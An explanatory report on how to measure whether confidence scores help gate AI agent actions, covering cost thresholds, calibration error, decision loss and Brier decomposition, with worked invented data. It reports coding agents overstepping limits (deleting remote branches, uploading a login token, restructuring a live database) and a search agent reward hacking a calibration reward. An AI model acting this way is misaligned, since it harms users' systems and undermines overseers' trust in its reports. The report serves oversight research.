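# Measuring whether confidence scores improve decisions in AI agent oversight

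## The decision a confidence score is meant to improve

A confidence score for an AI agent is a number from 0 to 1 that people read as the probability that the agent's proposed action or answer is right. Overseers use these scores to decide which actions can run immediately and which should wait for a check. For that purpose, a score is useful only if it improves their decisions. Researchers measure this in several ways, and the measures do not always rank the same score highest.

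### Agents and gates

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text. The surrounding software treats some of that text as requests, carries them out (a web search, a database query, a command on a computer) and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next request. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, describes how mistakes spread through this loop. If the model invents an input for a tool call, the tool returns something misleading, later steps build on it, and there may be no outside signal of the error until the task is over. This is why there is interest in judging individual actions before they run.

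Some of the mistakes are hard to undo. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal incident log. A coding agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a code base) on a remote server after misreading an instruction. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster or tried to restructure a live database. The post attributes all of these to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in ways the user had not intended. An action can therefore be wrong even when the command runs without error.

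A gate is a rule that lets an action run or sends it for review, depending on the score. Without a gate, according to Alves and Vermeersch (2026) in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, either the agent acts on everything, errors included, or a reviewer sees everything and the agent can work no faster than the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, writes the gate for agent actions as a single inequality. The gate allows an action if its risk score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it, which means handing it to a person or a stronger model instead of carrying it out. Turan's risk scores run from 0 to 100, but this report defines a risk score as one minus the confidence score, which is the probability that the action is wrong.

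Not all oversight works this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) finds three common patterns in deployed systems: approval before every consequential action, review of results afterwards, and escalation when a risk signal such as low confidence appears. Only the last needs a score. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call already contains an escalation decision, since an agent that makes the call has chosen not to ask. Without a gate, the agent makes that decision itself.

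Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is a large deployed example. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026 an automated check has replaced the user's own approval as the default on several subscription plans. A separate model decides whether to allow each action outside a set of routine ones. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another route, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session the user has to approve actions by hand again. The check produces a yes or a no rather than a probability, but it involves the same trade-off between needless blocks and missed dangerous actions as setting a threshold. Its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a separate set of 52 real cases of overeagerness. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines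 whatever the first has flagged, reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless block.

### Where the scores come from

Five kinds of score are in common use.

- **Stated confidence.** Someone prompts the model to express its certainty as a number or a category, which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call verbal confidence.
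- **Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, and the average of their logarithms serves as a score for the whole output.
- **A probe on internal states.** A small classifier, trained on graded examples, reads the numbers inside the model while it works; the probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained has 2,305 parameters, against some two billion in the model it reads.
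- **A judging model.** A second model call assesses the proposed action, usually in words, though *Proxy Confidence* (2026) instead takes the probabilities that the second model assigns to its tokens.
- **A trained failure monitor.** A separate predictor learns from past runs with known outcomes, as in Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe as turning features of a whole run into a probability of success.

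Which confidence scores an overseer can use depends partly on their access to the model. A probe needs the model's internal states. Companies that sell a model as an online service seldom expose these, and some also withhold token probabilities. Stated confidence is easier to get because it needs only text, but there is reason to doubt it. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) cites findings that agents are highly overconfident when they state a number.

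### The cost rule

Two costs determine where the threshold should lie. Let c_l be the cost of a review, which is mostly the reviewer's time (l stands for labour), and let c_w be the cost of a wrong action that nobody catches. Suppose that running a right action costs nothing, a review always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs more than a review. Let r be the probability that the action is wrong.

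If the action runs, it costs c_w with probability r and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is r × c_w. If it goes to review, the cost is c_l whether the action was wrong or right. Review is the cheaper course when

c_l < r × c_w, that is, when r > c_l / c_w.

The ratio on the right is the risk threshold, p_t. At that risk, the decision-maker is indifferent between the two options. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the same rule in terms of confidence: escalate when the probability of being right falls below 1 − c_l/c_w.

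If an uncaught error causes a loss equivalent to 20 reviews, p_t is 1/20, or 5%. An action with a 3% risk of error then has an expected loss of 0.6 reviews if it runs unchecked, so it should run. At 8% risk, the expected loss is 1.6 reviews, so the action should wait for review.

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an item instead of guessing its class. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of the problem. Chow's threshold also covers the case in which a correct decision has a cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates it to a ratio that compares both alternatives with a correct decision: the extra cost of rejecting an item, divided by the extra cost of getting its class wrong. If a correct decision has zero cost, the ratio reduces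 to c_l/c_w.

The costs are a matter of judgement, and the threshold depends heavily on them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju test language models with errors four times as costly as escalations, which puts the threshold p_t at 25%. In Turan's cost table, a needless escalation costs 1 and letting through an action that should have been blocked costs 50. If such actions were the only danger, the threshold would be 2%. Running an action that needed approval costs only 5, and escalating it costs nothing. For that error alone, the threshold is one in six, about 17%. A risk score that combines the two kinds of error therefore has no single right threshold unless their proportions stay fixed.

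This rule matters for measurement because it makes a gate's decision depend only on which side of the threshold an action falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the machine should accept a label whose probability exceeds 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. With p_t at 5%, mistaking a risk of 40% for one of 90% doesn't change the overseer's decision, but mistaking 6% for 4% lets through an action that should have waited.

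The derivation also assumes that the stated risk is the true risk. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that when stated risks are off by a constant amount, in either direction, the expected cost grows with the size of the bias. If every stated risk is five percentage points too low, a gate set at 5% stops only actions whose true risk is above 10%, and those between 5% and 10% run without review. If stated risks are too high, the gate sends reviewers actions that were safe enough to run.

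The assumption that a review catches the error looks weaker still. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If a review catches only a share q of errors, it saves q × r × c_w instead of r × c_w, and the threshold rises to c_l/(q × c_w). For an error worth 20 reviews, a q of 13.6% raises the threshold from 5% to about 37%. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, the share fell to about 5%, and at that level reviewing even an action certain to be wrong would only break even. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, so the exact share may not carry over to other reviewers, but any failure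 to catch errors raises the threshold.

### Calibration and discrimination

A risk score can be poorly calibrated, and it can also fail to distinguish riskier actions from safer ones. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten actions with a stated risk of 10% turns out wrong, and likewise for every other stated value. The cost rule relies on calibration because it compares the stated risk directly with p_t. But a calibrated score may still not distinguish between actions. Lin and colleagues give the standard counterexample of a score that assigns the overall success rate to every case, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help in deciding which cases to check.

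Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong actions above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means every wrong action ranks above every right one.

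Alves and Vermeersch measured AUROC for several kinds of score on the same answers. Their probe reached 0.88, token probabilities 0.80, a judging model 0.72 and stated confidence 0.57. The answers all came from one small model, nearly all of them to questions about a passage of text it had just received, and none was an agent's action. The same model also served as the judge, so a stronger judge might well do better.

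AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every stated risk by ten leaves AUROC unchanged, but a gate with a 5% threshold would then allow an action whose stated risk had been 40%. Recalibration, which remaps scores after the fact to match observed frequencies, can correct this kind of error. It cannot add discrimination that the scores lack because, as Alves and Vermeersch note, a remapping that keeps the scores in order leaves the ranking unchanged.

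In this report, "positive" means "this action is wrong". A true positive is a wrong action that the gate flags, and a false positive is a correct action that it flags. Much of the literature on language models instead codes a correct answer as 1. Switching conventions leaves AUROC unchanged if the score is also reversed, but the false positive rate is then calculated over different actions.

### One thousand invented actions

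Measures can be compared on the same small, invented data set. An agent proposed 1,000 actions, and a later check of all of them found that 100 were wrong. There are four risk scores to choose from.

| Score | Actions in group | Wrong actions | Stated risk | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 700 | 7 | 10% | 1% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 40% | 15% |
| B | 100 | 63 | 90% | 63% |
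| B-recalibrated | 700 | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| B-recalibrated | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15% |
| B-recalibrated | 100 | 63 | 63% | 63% |
| C | 60 | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| C | 940 | 43 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Score A is the constant score from the counterexample, which is calibrated but does not separate correct actions from wrong ones. Score B sorts the actions into three groups with very different error rates but overstates the risk in all of them. B-recalibrated keeps the same groups and assigns each its true error rate. Score C is also calibrated. It isolates a small group of actions that are almost all wrong, but gives the same score to 940 actions that include the other 43 errors.

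When p_t is 5%, a gate using score A or B sends all 1,000 actions to review, because no stated risk is lower than 10%. A gate using B-recalibrated sends 300, and one using C sends 60. If an uncaught error is only as bad as two reviews, p_t is 50%. The gate then sends no actions to review with score A, the same 100 with either version of B, and the same 60 as before with C. Recalibrating B therefore saves 700 reviews when p_t is 5% but makes no difference when it is 50%.

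If every action were checked, anyone could count the errors each gate would have missed and the needless reviews it would have triggered. An overseer has to choose a score before then, using a test sample and often without an agreed way to weigh missed errors against needless reviews. The choice usually rests on a summary figure, such as the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies; the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome; or the net benefit, which weighs errors caught against needless reviews. Which figure, computed in advance, should an overseer use to choose between scores?

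## Expected calibration error and what it guarantees

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of a language model's calibration, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). To calculate it, an evaluator groups test cases by their stated probability, finds the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

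ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |s_k − o_k|

Here N is the number of cases, n_k is the number in group k, s_k is the group's mean stated risk and o_k is the share of the group that turned out wrong. Confidence scores give the same result as risk scores, because replacing s_k and o_k with 1 − s_k and 1 − o_k doesn't change the size of the gap between them.

### ECE on the invented data

Of the four invented scores, only B has gaps between stated and observed risk.

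| Stated risk | Share of actions | Share actually wrong | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 15% | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 63% | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1.0 | 10% | | 0.140 |

The other three scores have an ECE of zero, so A is as good as B-recalibrated and C by this measure, and better than B. But A gives every action the same score, so its AUROC is only 0.5, compared with 0.78 for C and 0.90 for both versions of B.

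Assigning zero risk to all 1,000 actions would be even less useful, but it would also give a lower ECE than B. The ECE would equal the overall error rate, 0.10. For an agent that errs once in a hundred actions, it would be 0.01. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE.

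B overstates the risk in every group, so its ECE equals its mean stated risk (24%) minus the overall error rate (10%). This shortcut works whenever the gaps between stated risk and actual error rate all have the same sign. It is useful for reading results on agents because their stated confidence is mostly too high.

### Bins and sample size

Each score in the invented data takes at most three values, so the groups are obvious. Real scores can take hundreds of values, some of which appear only once, so evaluators usually group neighbouring values into bins. Ten bins of equal width is a common choice.

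*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel within a bin, so binning can hide them. Suppose 500 actions have a stated risk of 2% and a true error rate of 8%, and another 500 have a stated risk of 8% and a true error rate of 2%. Both groups fall into the lowest of ten bins, where the mean stated risk and the error rate are both 5%, so the measured ECE is zero. The true ECE is 0.06, and a gate with a threshold of 5% would let the riskier half run and send the safer half to review. This is a concern for agents because costly errors call for low thresholds, and every threshold below 10% falls inside that bin.

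Using more bins reduces this problem but adds noise. The number of errors in a bin varies by chance, so even a calibrated score has gaps in a finite sample. ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so they don't cancel out. If an evaluator measured score A on 100 new actions from the same agent, the ECE would average 0.024, although its true value is zero. If a calibrated score instead gave slightly different risks, all close to 10%, and the evaluator split the 100 actions into ten bins of ten, the ECE would average about 0.07. With one action per bin, it would average 0.18, which is higher than the true ECE of score B.

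*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses this bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. The bias fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. The paper cites earlier work that recommends making the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, which would mean roughly ten bins for 1,000 cases.

Language models add another difficulty because they state confidence in only a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. Small changes in the bin boundaries then move many cases into different bins at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins.

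ECESweep makes the choice of bins less arbitrary by using the most bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the score, then comparing the classifier's predictions with the stated probabilities. Either method may give a steadier estimate, but the constant score A would still appear perfectly calibrated.

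### Recalibration and ranking

An evaluator who finds a large ECE can often reduce it without changing the model. The three best-known methods use cases with known outcomes to fit a function that adjusts the scores, then apply it to new scores. Two of them work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one number, T. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. No score crosses 50%. Temperature scaling cannot repair score B, which needs a T of about 0.5 to move 10% to 1% and a T of about 4 to move 90% to 63%.

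**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can shift all the scores up or down. It comes much closer to calibrating score B. A Platt curve through the true rates of the two outer groups would give the middle group a risk of 7.6% instead of 15%, and the ECE would fall from 0.14 to about 0.015.

**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases. It starts from the observed frequency at each score and merges neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower frequency. For score B, the three frequencies already rise with the score, so the method reproduces B-recalibrated exactly. It can fit more shapes than the other two methods but needs more data, because each step is estimated only from the cases in it.

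A strictly increasing remapping keeps the scores in order, so AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling as long as the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because merging two groups of scores creates new ties.

Experiments on agents show the same pattern. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling with T fixed at 1.5 to agents that answer questions with a search tool. On one question set, the ECE of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 0.363 to 0.311, while its AUROC stayed at 0.563. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) fitted the temperature to data and reduced ECE much more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The confidence score was the average token probability in the agent's last step. Its ECE fell from 0.424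 to 0.139, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

For a gate, a strictly increasing remapping of the score has the same effect as moving the threshold. B-recalibrated with a threshold of 5% sends 300 actions to review, and the original score B sends the same 300 with a threshold of 25%. Recalibration is therefore most useful to people who read the score as a literal probability and have no outcome data for adjusting the threshold themselves.

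### What a low ECE guarantees

The best argument for calibration is that ECE limits the loss from trusting a score. Suppose a group of actions has stated risk s and true error rate o. The gate makes the wrong choice for this group only if the threshold p_t lies between s and o. If it reviews actions that should have run, it loses (p_t − o) × c_w per action, where c_w is the loss from an uncaught error. If it runs actions that should have been reviewed, it loses (o − p_t) × c_w per action. Because p_t is between s and o, neither loss can exceed |s − o| × c_w. Averaged over all actions, the loss from miscalibration is therefore at most ECE × c_w per action, wherever the threshold lies.

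The actual loss is often much smaller. The worst threshold for score B is just under 10%, where the gate needlessly reviews the 700 actions whose true risk is 1%. The loss per action is 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.063 times the loss from an error, which is less than half of what the ECE of 0.14 allows. The other two gaps add no loss at that threshold because the stated and true risks are both above it.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, extend the idea from gates to every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of options. They start from swap regret, a measure from game theory and online learning of how much better a decision-maker would have done by replacing every instance of one option with another, such as reviewing everything they had let run. Hu and Wu allow a different replacement for each stated probability. The best replacement is then the option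 the decision-maker would have chosen had they known the observed frequency, so the regret equals the gain from perfect recalibration.

With a threshold of 5%, for example, score B's gate reviews all 1,000 actions. Its ordinary swap regret is zero because letting them all run would be worse. Each of the 100 errors counts as much as 20 reviews, or 2,000 reviews in total. The finer version allows a swap for just the 700 actions with a stated risk of 10%, which avoids 700 reviews but lets seven errors through.

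Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such regret over all these decision problems. A score with a CDL of 0.02 can cost no trusting user more than 2% of the difference between their best and worst possible payoff, whatever their options and priorities. Hu and Wu show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound is credited to earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues. It holds because the expected payoff of any one option changes by at most |s − o| when the probability changes from s to o. The user picks the option with the highest expected payoff at s. Another option may be best at o, but moving from s to o can raise its payoff by at most |s − o| and lower the chosen option's payoff by at most the same amount, so it can end up ahead by no more than 2 × |s − o|. Averaging over groups gives twice the ECE. The factor of two disappears for a gate because the payoff of a review does not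 depend on the risk.

An example from Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, comes close to the upper limit. A forecast gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, and it never rains on them. On the other half it gives 49.99%, and it always rains. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50% is wrong every day and could have been right every day. If a correct choice pays 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is 1. The ECE is 0.5001, and twice that is just over 1. (Hartline and colleagues state the bound without the factor of two, but their own example needs it.)

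At the other extreme, Hu and Wu describe a forecast that gives 40% when the true frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. Its ECE is 0.2, but the umbrella carrier loses nothing because neither error crosses 50%. The forecast would still mislead someone with a threshold of 30%. In another of their examples, the loss is small for every user. The forecast uses 100 evenly spaced values, each one percentage point too high. Its ECE is 0.01, but its CDL is at most 0.0008 because any given threshold falls inside only one of the 100 gaps between forecast and true frequency.

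The guarantee is weaker for agents whose errors are more harmful, because a gate's maximum loss from miscalibration, ECE × c_w, grows with the loss from an error. Since c_w equals c_l/p_t, this maximum equals ECE/p_t reviews per action. With a threshold of 5% and an ECE of 0.01, the loss is at most a fifth of a review per action. With an ECE of 0.05, the limit is one full review per action, and an overseer can already guarantee doing no worse than that by ignoring the score and reviewing everything. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the ECE is well below the risk threshold, and the more harmful an uncaught error would be, the lower the ECE has to be.

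A small ECE also leaves room for manipulation. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a provider who wants to influence a user's decisions but must keep the ECE within a fixed limit. In the paper's main case, the provider's best strategy is to make high probabilities too high and low ones too low, and to stay calibrated in the middle. A company that sells both an agent and its risk score may similarly want users to review fewer actions. Suppose its score gives a risk of 4% for 100 out of 1,000 actions whose true risk is 14%, and gives the true risk for the rest. The ECE is only 0.01, but all 100 actions pass a gate set at 5%, and about 14 of them are wrong.

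Zero ECE does ensure that trusting a score is never worse than ignoring it, because the user makes the choice that suits the true frequency in each group. Trusting score B can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose p_t is 35%, so that an uncaught error is as bad as 2.86 reviews. Reviewing nothing is then equivalent to 286 reviews. The gate using B reviews 300 actions and misses seven errors, which is equivalent to 320 reviews. With B-recalibrated, the total is equivalent to 206 reviews.

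Score A also gives this protection, but no other benefit. Its CDL is zero, and at a threshold of 35% its total loss is 286, the same as with no score. At a threshold of 50%, where a missed error counts as much as two reviews, A's gate misses all 100 errors, for a loss of 200. B's gate reviews 100 actions and catches 63 errors, for a loss of 174. B leads to better decisions despite its worse ECE. This can happen because CDL compares a score only with a recalibrated version of itself, and neither CDL nor ECE measures how well the score separates risky actions from safe ones (its resolution).

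### Estimating the loss from a sample

CDL is closer than ECE to what an overseer wants to know, but it is hard to measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated score whose values are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Every value occurs only once in any finite sample, so a user could in hindsight replace each stated probability with its outcome. The CDL calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample. The paper proves more generally that no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who acts on the exact stated probability and approach zero on growing samples from a calibrated score.

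Some measures avoid this by ignoring small changes in the scores, such as the distance to calibration, which is the average amount by which a score would have to change to become calibrated. But a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. The rain forecast is about 0.01 percentage points away from a constant forecast of 50%, which would be calibrated, yet the person with the umbrella is wrong every day. Hartline and colleagues show that if the distance to calibration is ε, adding random noise to the scores gives them an ECE and a CDL of at most the order of √ε. They also prove that no method of this type can achieve a better rate. However, the noise can destroy useful information. The rain forecast would be perfect if someone reversed it, but not after adding enough noise to protect a user who trusts it.

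Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask the user to round the score to a coarse grid before acting on it. Many cases then share each value, so a decision rule chosen in hindsight has less room to fit individual cases. The regret of anyone who rounds to the same bins is then at most twice the binned ECE. This may be the best defence of the ordinary binned measure, but it applies only to people who act on the binned score. The binned measure's estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. The paper's own measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest grid points and chooses the grid so that the rounding error and the measured loss are about equal. Its estimation error shrinks almost with the square root of the sample size, and no measure with the same guarantee can do better than the square root.

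The advantage is less certain for small samples. With 1,000 cases, the cube-root rate gives 0.1, while the new rate gives about 0.2 (0.03 times a logarithmic factor of about seven), ignoring constants in both. In the paper's experiments, however, the new measure had the lowest estimation variance in most settings. Rounding also causes problems when thresholds are low. A grid of ten steps, about right for the binned measure with 1,000 cases, cannot distinguish a 3% risk from an 8% risk, as an overseer with a 5% threshold needs to do.

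### Calibration studies of agents

Three studies from 2026 measured the calibration of agents directly. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately, and Zhang and colleagues calculated a confidence score from the record of a completed run. Hathidara (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*) trained an agent to predict at each step whether its current attempt would succeed. All three reduced ECE substantially. The table gives selected results before and after each change.

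| Study and change | ECE | AUROC | Agent's success rate | Decision measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues: reward with a margin for correct answers | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 | 34.8% → 36.6% | No |
| Xuan and colleagues: reward with a full Brier penalty | 0.610 → 0.027 | 0.702 → 0.983 | 34.8% → 21.2% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: stated confidence replaced by a trained score | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.614 → 0.644 | Unaffected | No |
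| Hathidara: stated confidence trained on final outcomes | 0.419 → 0.053–0.115 | 0.689 → 0.737–0.790 (first three steps) | 20.1% → 18.9–20.3% | Simulated afterwards |

Xuan and colleagues began with a pilot study of how tools affect a model's confidence. They compared three versions of a three-billion-parameter model, one answering from memory, one using a tool when prompted, and one using a tool after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They measured mean confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it rose from 0.879 without search to 0.901 with prompting and 0.948 after training. On mathematics problems with a code interpreter, it fell, for example from 0.971 to 0.890 on the MATH-500 set. The researchers suggest that the results differ because faulty code produces error messages,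 whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not.

The pilot measured neither ECE nor confidence on correct answers. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% to 43.1% over the same three versions, so some increase in overall confidence was justified. ECE can depend heavily on accuracy, because an agent that is confident about nearly everything has an ECE close to its error rate. In later results from the same study, the search agent in the table had an ECE of 0.610 when it searched a stored copy of Wikipedia and got 34.8% of the questions right. With live web search, it got 76% right and its ECE was about 0.2.

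The second row of the table shows why a confidence score should not be judged apart from the agent that produces it. The reward in that row gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Both ECE and AUROC improved more than under any other reward, but the agent answered far fewer questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The incentive itself looks sound, because Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this reward always favours the answer more likely to be correct. Rewards for calibration alone lack this property, because a model can earn the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence.

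The problem may be that the incentive is weak on hard questions. For a model that states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so improving that chance from 5% to 10% raises the expected reward by only 0.0075. Under a reward for accuracy alone, the same improvement would raise it by 0.05. The reward in the first row of the table keeps a gap of at least one point between correct and incorrect answers, and accuracy held up.

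Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, leaves the agent unchanged. It summarises the token probabilities from a whole run in 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, and feeds them to a simple logistic model. They tested it on eight benchmarks. The table shows the result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where nearly all of the improvement was in calibration. Even with the trained score, a successful run ranked above a failed one less than two-thirds of the time. When they trained the model on a different exam, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC was practically the same at 0.645, but ECE rose to 0.504. An overseer who adopts such a score should therefore expect to recalibrate it on local data.

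The score with the lowest ECE can also be worse at ranking runs. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, a version trained on the seven other benchmarks had the lowest ECE, at 0.118. A version trained on GAIA itself had an ECE of 0.142 but a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and a better Brier score. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the first version because of its ECE, but they don't test what an overseer would gain from either. The score is only available after the whole run, so it could help someone decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop an individual action.

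Hathidara's study comes closest to measuring a decision. A model with seven billion parameters worked through household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and stated its confidence at every step. Training with each of four versions of the reward lowered its ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara attributes much of this drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%. The shortcut from the invented data, here 0.475 minus 0.057, gives 0.418, almost exactly the original ECE. If the model had stated 5.7% confidence at every step, its ECE would have been about zero.

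Hathidara also tested whether the scores had become more useful by looking at the steps a selective gate would have let through. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, and the improvement was statistically clear for three of the four rewards. The scores were no better than before for deciding which tasks to attempt. If the agent had attempted only the half of tasks it was most confident about, its success rate would have been between 34.9% and 36.2% after training, compared with 36.2% without it. These figures come from sorting completed runs, with no gate or reviewer intervening, so the study does not measure what an intervention would have cost or whether it would have changed the outcome.

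## The Brier score and its parts

Poor calibration makes a Brier score worse, and so does a failure to separate risky actions from safe ones. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the stated risk of action i, and y_i is 1 if the action was wrong and 0 if it was right. A lower score is better. An action with a stated risk of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it turns out wrong and 0.81 if it turns out right.

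Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could raise their scores under other systems by "hedging", and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything but their real estimate. The original version adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so its values are twice those of the version used today. Brier warned that a good match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often they fall near 0 or 100%.

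### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate these two qualities. The derivation is short if the score takes only a few values. Suppose a share w_k of all actions has stated risk s_k, and a share o_k of that group turns out wrong. Each wrong action in the group has a squared error of (1 − s_k)² and each right one has s_k², so the group's average is

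o_k(1 − s_k)² + (1 − o_k)s_k² = (s_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k).

The term (s_k − o_k)² is zero only when the stated risk equals the observed frequency, which is why honest estimates get the best expected score. The term o_k(1 − o_k) doesn't depend on the stated risk. It is largest when half the group is wrong, and zero when the group is all right or all wrong.

Now let o be the overall error rate. Averaged over the groups, o_k(1 − o_k) equals o(1 − o) minus the variance of the group error rates. The full score is therefore

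Brier = Σ w_k(s_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The Brier score can be split into reliability error, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability error uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so large gaps count for more. Resolution is high when the groups have very different error rates, whatever risks the score assigns to them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of the recalibrated probabilities. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent errs, so it is the same for every score tested on the same actions.

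Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives the same parts by comparing the Brier scores of the original forecast, a recalibrated version of it, and a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Reliability error is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecast's score is than the constant forecast's, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

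The invented data already contain such a trio: score B, its recalibrated version B-recalibrated, and the constant score A. The overall error rate is 10%, so uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Score | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.90 |
| B-recalibrated | 0 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.78 |

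For B, the squared gaps between stated and observed risk are 0.09², 0.25² and 0.27². Weighted by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they add up to 0.025. The group error rates of 1%, 15% and 63% differ from the average by 9, 5 and 53 percentage points. Squaring these differences and applying the same weights gives a resolution of 0.034.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score ranks B slightly ahead of A, and recalibrating B widens the gap. But it also ranks C ahead of B-recalibrated, while AUROC ranks both versions of B well ahead of C. B-recalibrated and C are both perfectly calibrated, so calibration cannot explain the disagreement. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats the Brier score as an average over decision thresholds, and the section on such averages returns to this case.

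If a confidence score takes many values, an evaluator has to bin them, and the parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert explains that this happens because the calculation replaces each forecast with its bin's average, and the averages have a slightly different Brier score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) avoids arbitrary bins by using isotonic regression to choose the groups, and its parts add up exactly and are never negative.

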